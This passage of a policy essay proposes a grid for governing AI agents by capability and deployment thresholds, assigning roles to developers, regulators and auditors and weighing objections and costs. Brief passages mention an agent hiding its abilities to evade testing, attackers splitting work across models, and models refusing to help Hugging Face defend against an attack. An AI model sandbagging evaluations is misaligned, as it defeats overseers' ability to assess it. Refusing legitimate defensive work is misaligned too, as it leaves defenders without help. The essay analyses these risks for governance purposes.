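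These principles cover most of the safeguards in the grid, but they don't specify when each safeguard is due or how strict it should be. A developer could use the grid to decide both. Some principles are easier to apply than others, because methods for controlling one agent's permissions are better established than methods for keeping a group of agents stable.

The World Economic Forum's *From chatbots to personal assistants* (2026) comes closer to a combined rule for companies that use agents. It recommends expanding safeguards as an agent's scope grows and having people approve tasks with more serious consequences. It also recommends dividing access to critical systems instead of concentrating it in a single agent, which would limit the damage from one bad decision.

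### Who acts at each threshold

A developer can test its own model, delay a release and turn customers away, so it should carry out the response when a model crosses a capability threshold. It should not set the threshold alone, because the response costs it money. Campos and colleagues argue that regulators should in principle decide how much risk is tolerable, through a democratic process. They cite the FAA, which requires catastrophic aircraft failures to occur less than once in a billion flight hours.

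*A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) proposes that US federal agencies publish hazard levels for AI within six months, with required safeguards for each level. It uses biosafety levels and the government's nuclear hazard categories as models, and would place independent examiners inside AI companies. Hazard levels like these could define the rows of the grid, but the columns require information about use that no single developer has.

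Suppose an agent product runs on models from three developers, and each developer counts 400 organisations using the product through its model. The product has 400 user organisations if the three counts cover the same ones, but 1,200 if there is no overlap, which would put it past the threshold of 1,000. Only a body that can match the three developers' records can work out the total.

The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Establishing Foundational Principles and Thresholds for Multi-Agent AI Governance* proposes some of the infrastructure for this, including standard IDs for agents, registries of models and a system for reporting incidents. AI Frontiers' *The Challenges of Governing AI Agents* describes IDs that users and auditors could look up. If every agent had to present its ID before it acted, a bank could refuse payments from any agent that a regulator had suspended.

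Governments also need to give someone the authority to respond. In Britain, the AI Security Institute warns in *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026) that risks are now emerging earlier, during development, but says it is not seeking to mandate requirements for developers. The institute can test a model and advise, but another body would have to order a cap or a recall.

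OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* proposes that governments require developers, companies that host models, companies that offer them to users, and users to secure the systems they control. The table applies this division of responsibility to the grid.

| Event | Who measures it | Who responds | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| A model reaches a higher capability level | Developer | Developer prepares safeguards and may delay release | Government testers or independent auditors |
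| An agent gains a dangerous permission | Company that uses the agent | That company narrows the permission or requires approval | Auditors, from the records of the connected system |
| Use passes a threshold at one developer | Developer | Developer adds identity checks or caps | Government, from customers' reports |
| Use passes a threshold across several developers | Government or shared body | Government orders caps | Independent auditors |

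Companies will not always know what their agents can access, as PocketOS found, so a cloud provider that issues a token with full authority should also have to flag when an agent uses it.

When a cap covers several developers, the government has to divide it among them. Dividing it in proportion to each developer's current number of customers would protect the largest developer from competition. The government could instead reserve part of the total for newcomers, or give larger shares to developers with lower failure rates.

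### Objections

Deployment thresholds give companies with popular products duties that their less popular rivals avoid. Developers can object that this penalises success, but a company with more users also exposes more people to its mistakes and can spread the cost of safeguards more widely. A $2 million audit costs 40 cents per user for a product with five million users, and $40 per user for one with 50,000.

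Sudden increases in requirements cause more trouble than gradual ones. A developer with 990 customers might refuse the next 20 to avoid a requirement that starts at 1,000, even though its agent is safe. A regulator can reduce this incentive by phasing in audits and by raising the deployment cap for developers with good records, much as airlines with low engine shutdown rates are allowed to fly longer routes. For highly capable agents, however, the requirements are partly meant to slow growth.

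A company might also split its deployment to stay below a threshold. If it sold the same agent under five brands with 900 customers each, no brand would reach 1,000, although the agent would have up to 4,500 customers. The law could count all products that share a model or an owner as one deployment, much as SB 53 adds in the revenue of affiliates. This would not work for open-weight models, because nobody can count the copies. The simplest solution for them is to treat publishing the weights as release to the public from the first day.

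Users can split their activity too, by sending each part of an attack to a different model. Counting customers will not reveal this, but IDs attached to the agents' actions might, because the target could see that several agents were working for the same person.

Another objection is that some harms do not require wide use. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* distinguishes harms that require a hundred teams of misusers from harms for which one team is too many. A developer can learn something about the first kind from how often people jailbroke its earlier models, but not about the second. Under a "both" rule, safeguards against the second kind would be delayed until the agent was widely used, even though one team could cause the harm before then. The grid therefore requires an audit of a highly capable agent even if it has no customers.

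That still leaves agents whose abilities the tests miss. In the example with 1,000 agents, 12 dangerous ones cross neither threshold, and an agent that hides its abilities could be among them. If its developer rated its capability low and kept it inside the company, the grid would require only logging. Stricter rules for dangerous permissions would help, but only if the developer knew what the agent could access.

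The last objection is that safeguards such as OpenAI's monitoring take a lot of computing power, and that excessive caution can hurt the people it is supposed to protect. Forlini reports that Hugging Face turned to an open Chinese model after Anthropic's models refused to help it against the attack in July. Vetted access could have prevented this if Hugging Face had already had it, which is a reason to verify defenders before an emergency.

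How much to spend on safeguards depends on how much harm the agents could do. Suppose full safeguards cost $10 million per agent and preparation costs $500,000. In the example, the "either" rule applies full safeguards to 412 agents, at a cost of $4.12 billion. The sequence costs $905 million but gives full safeguards to 46 fewer dangerous agents. The "either" rule therefore costs about $70 million for each additional dangerous agent it covers. That price would be too high for agents that misplace invoices, even if the safeguards prevented all the harm, but low for agents that could shut down a power grid.
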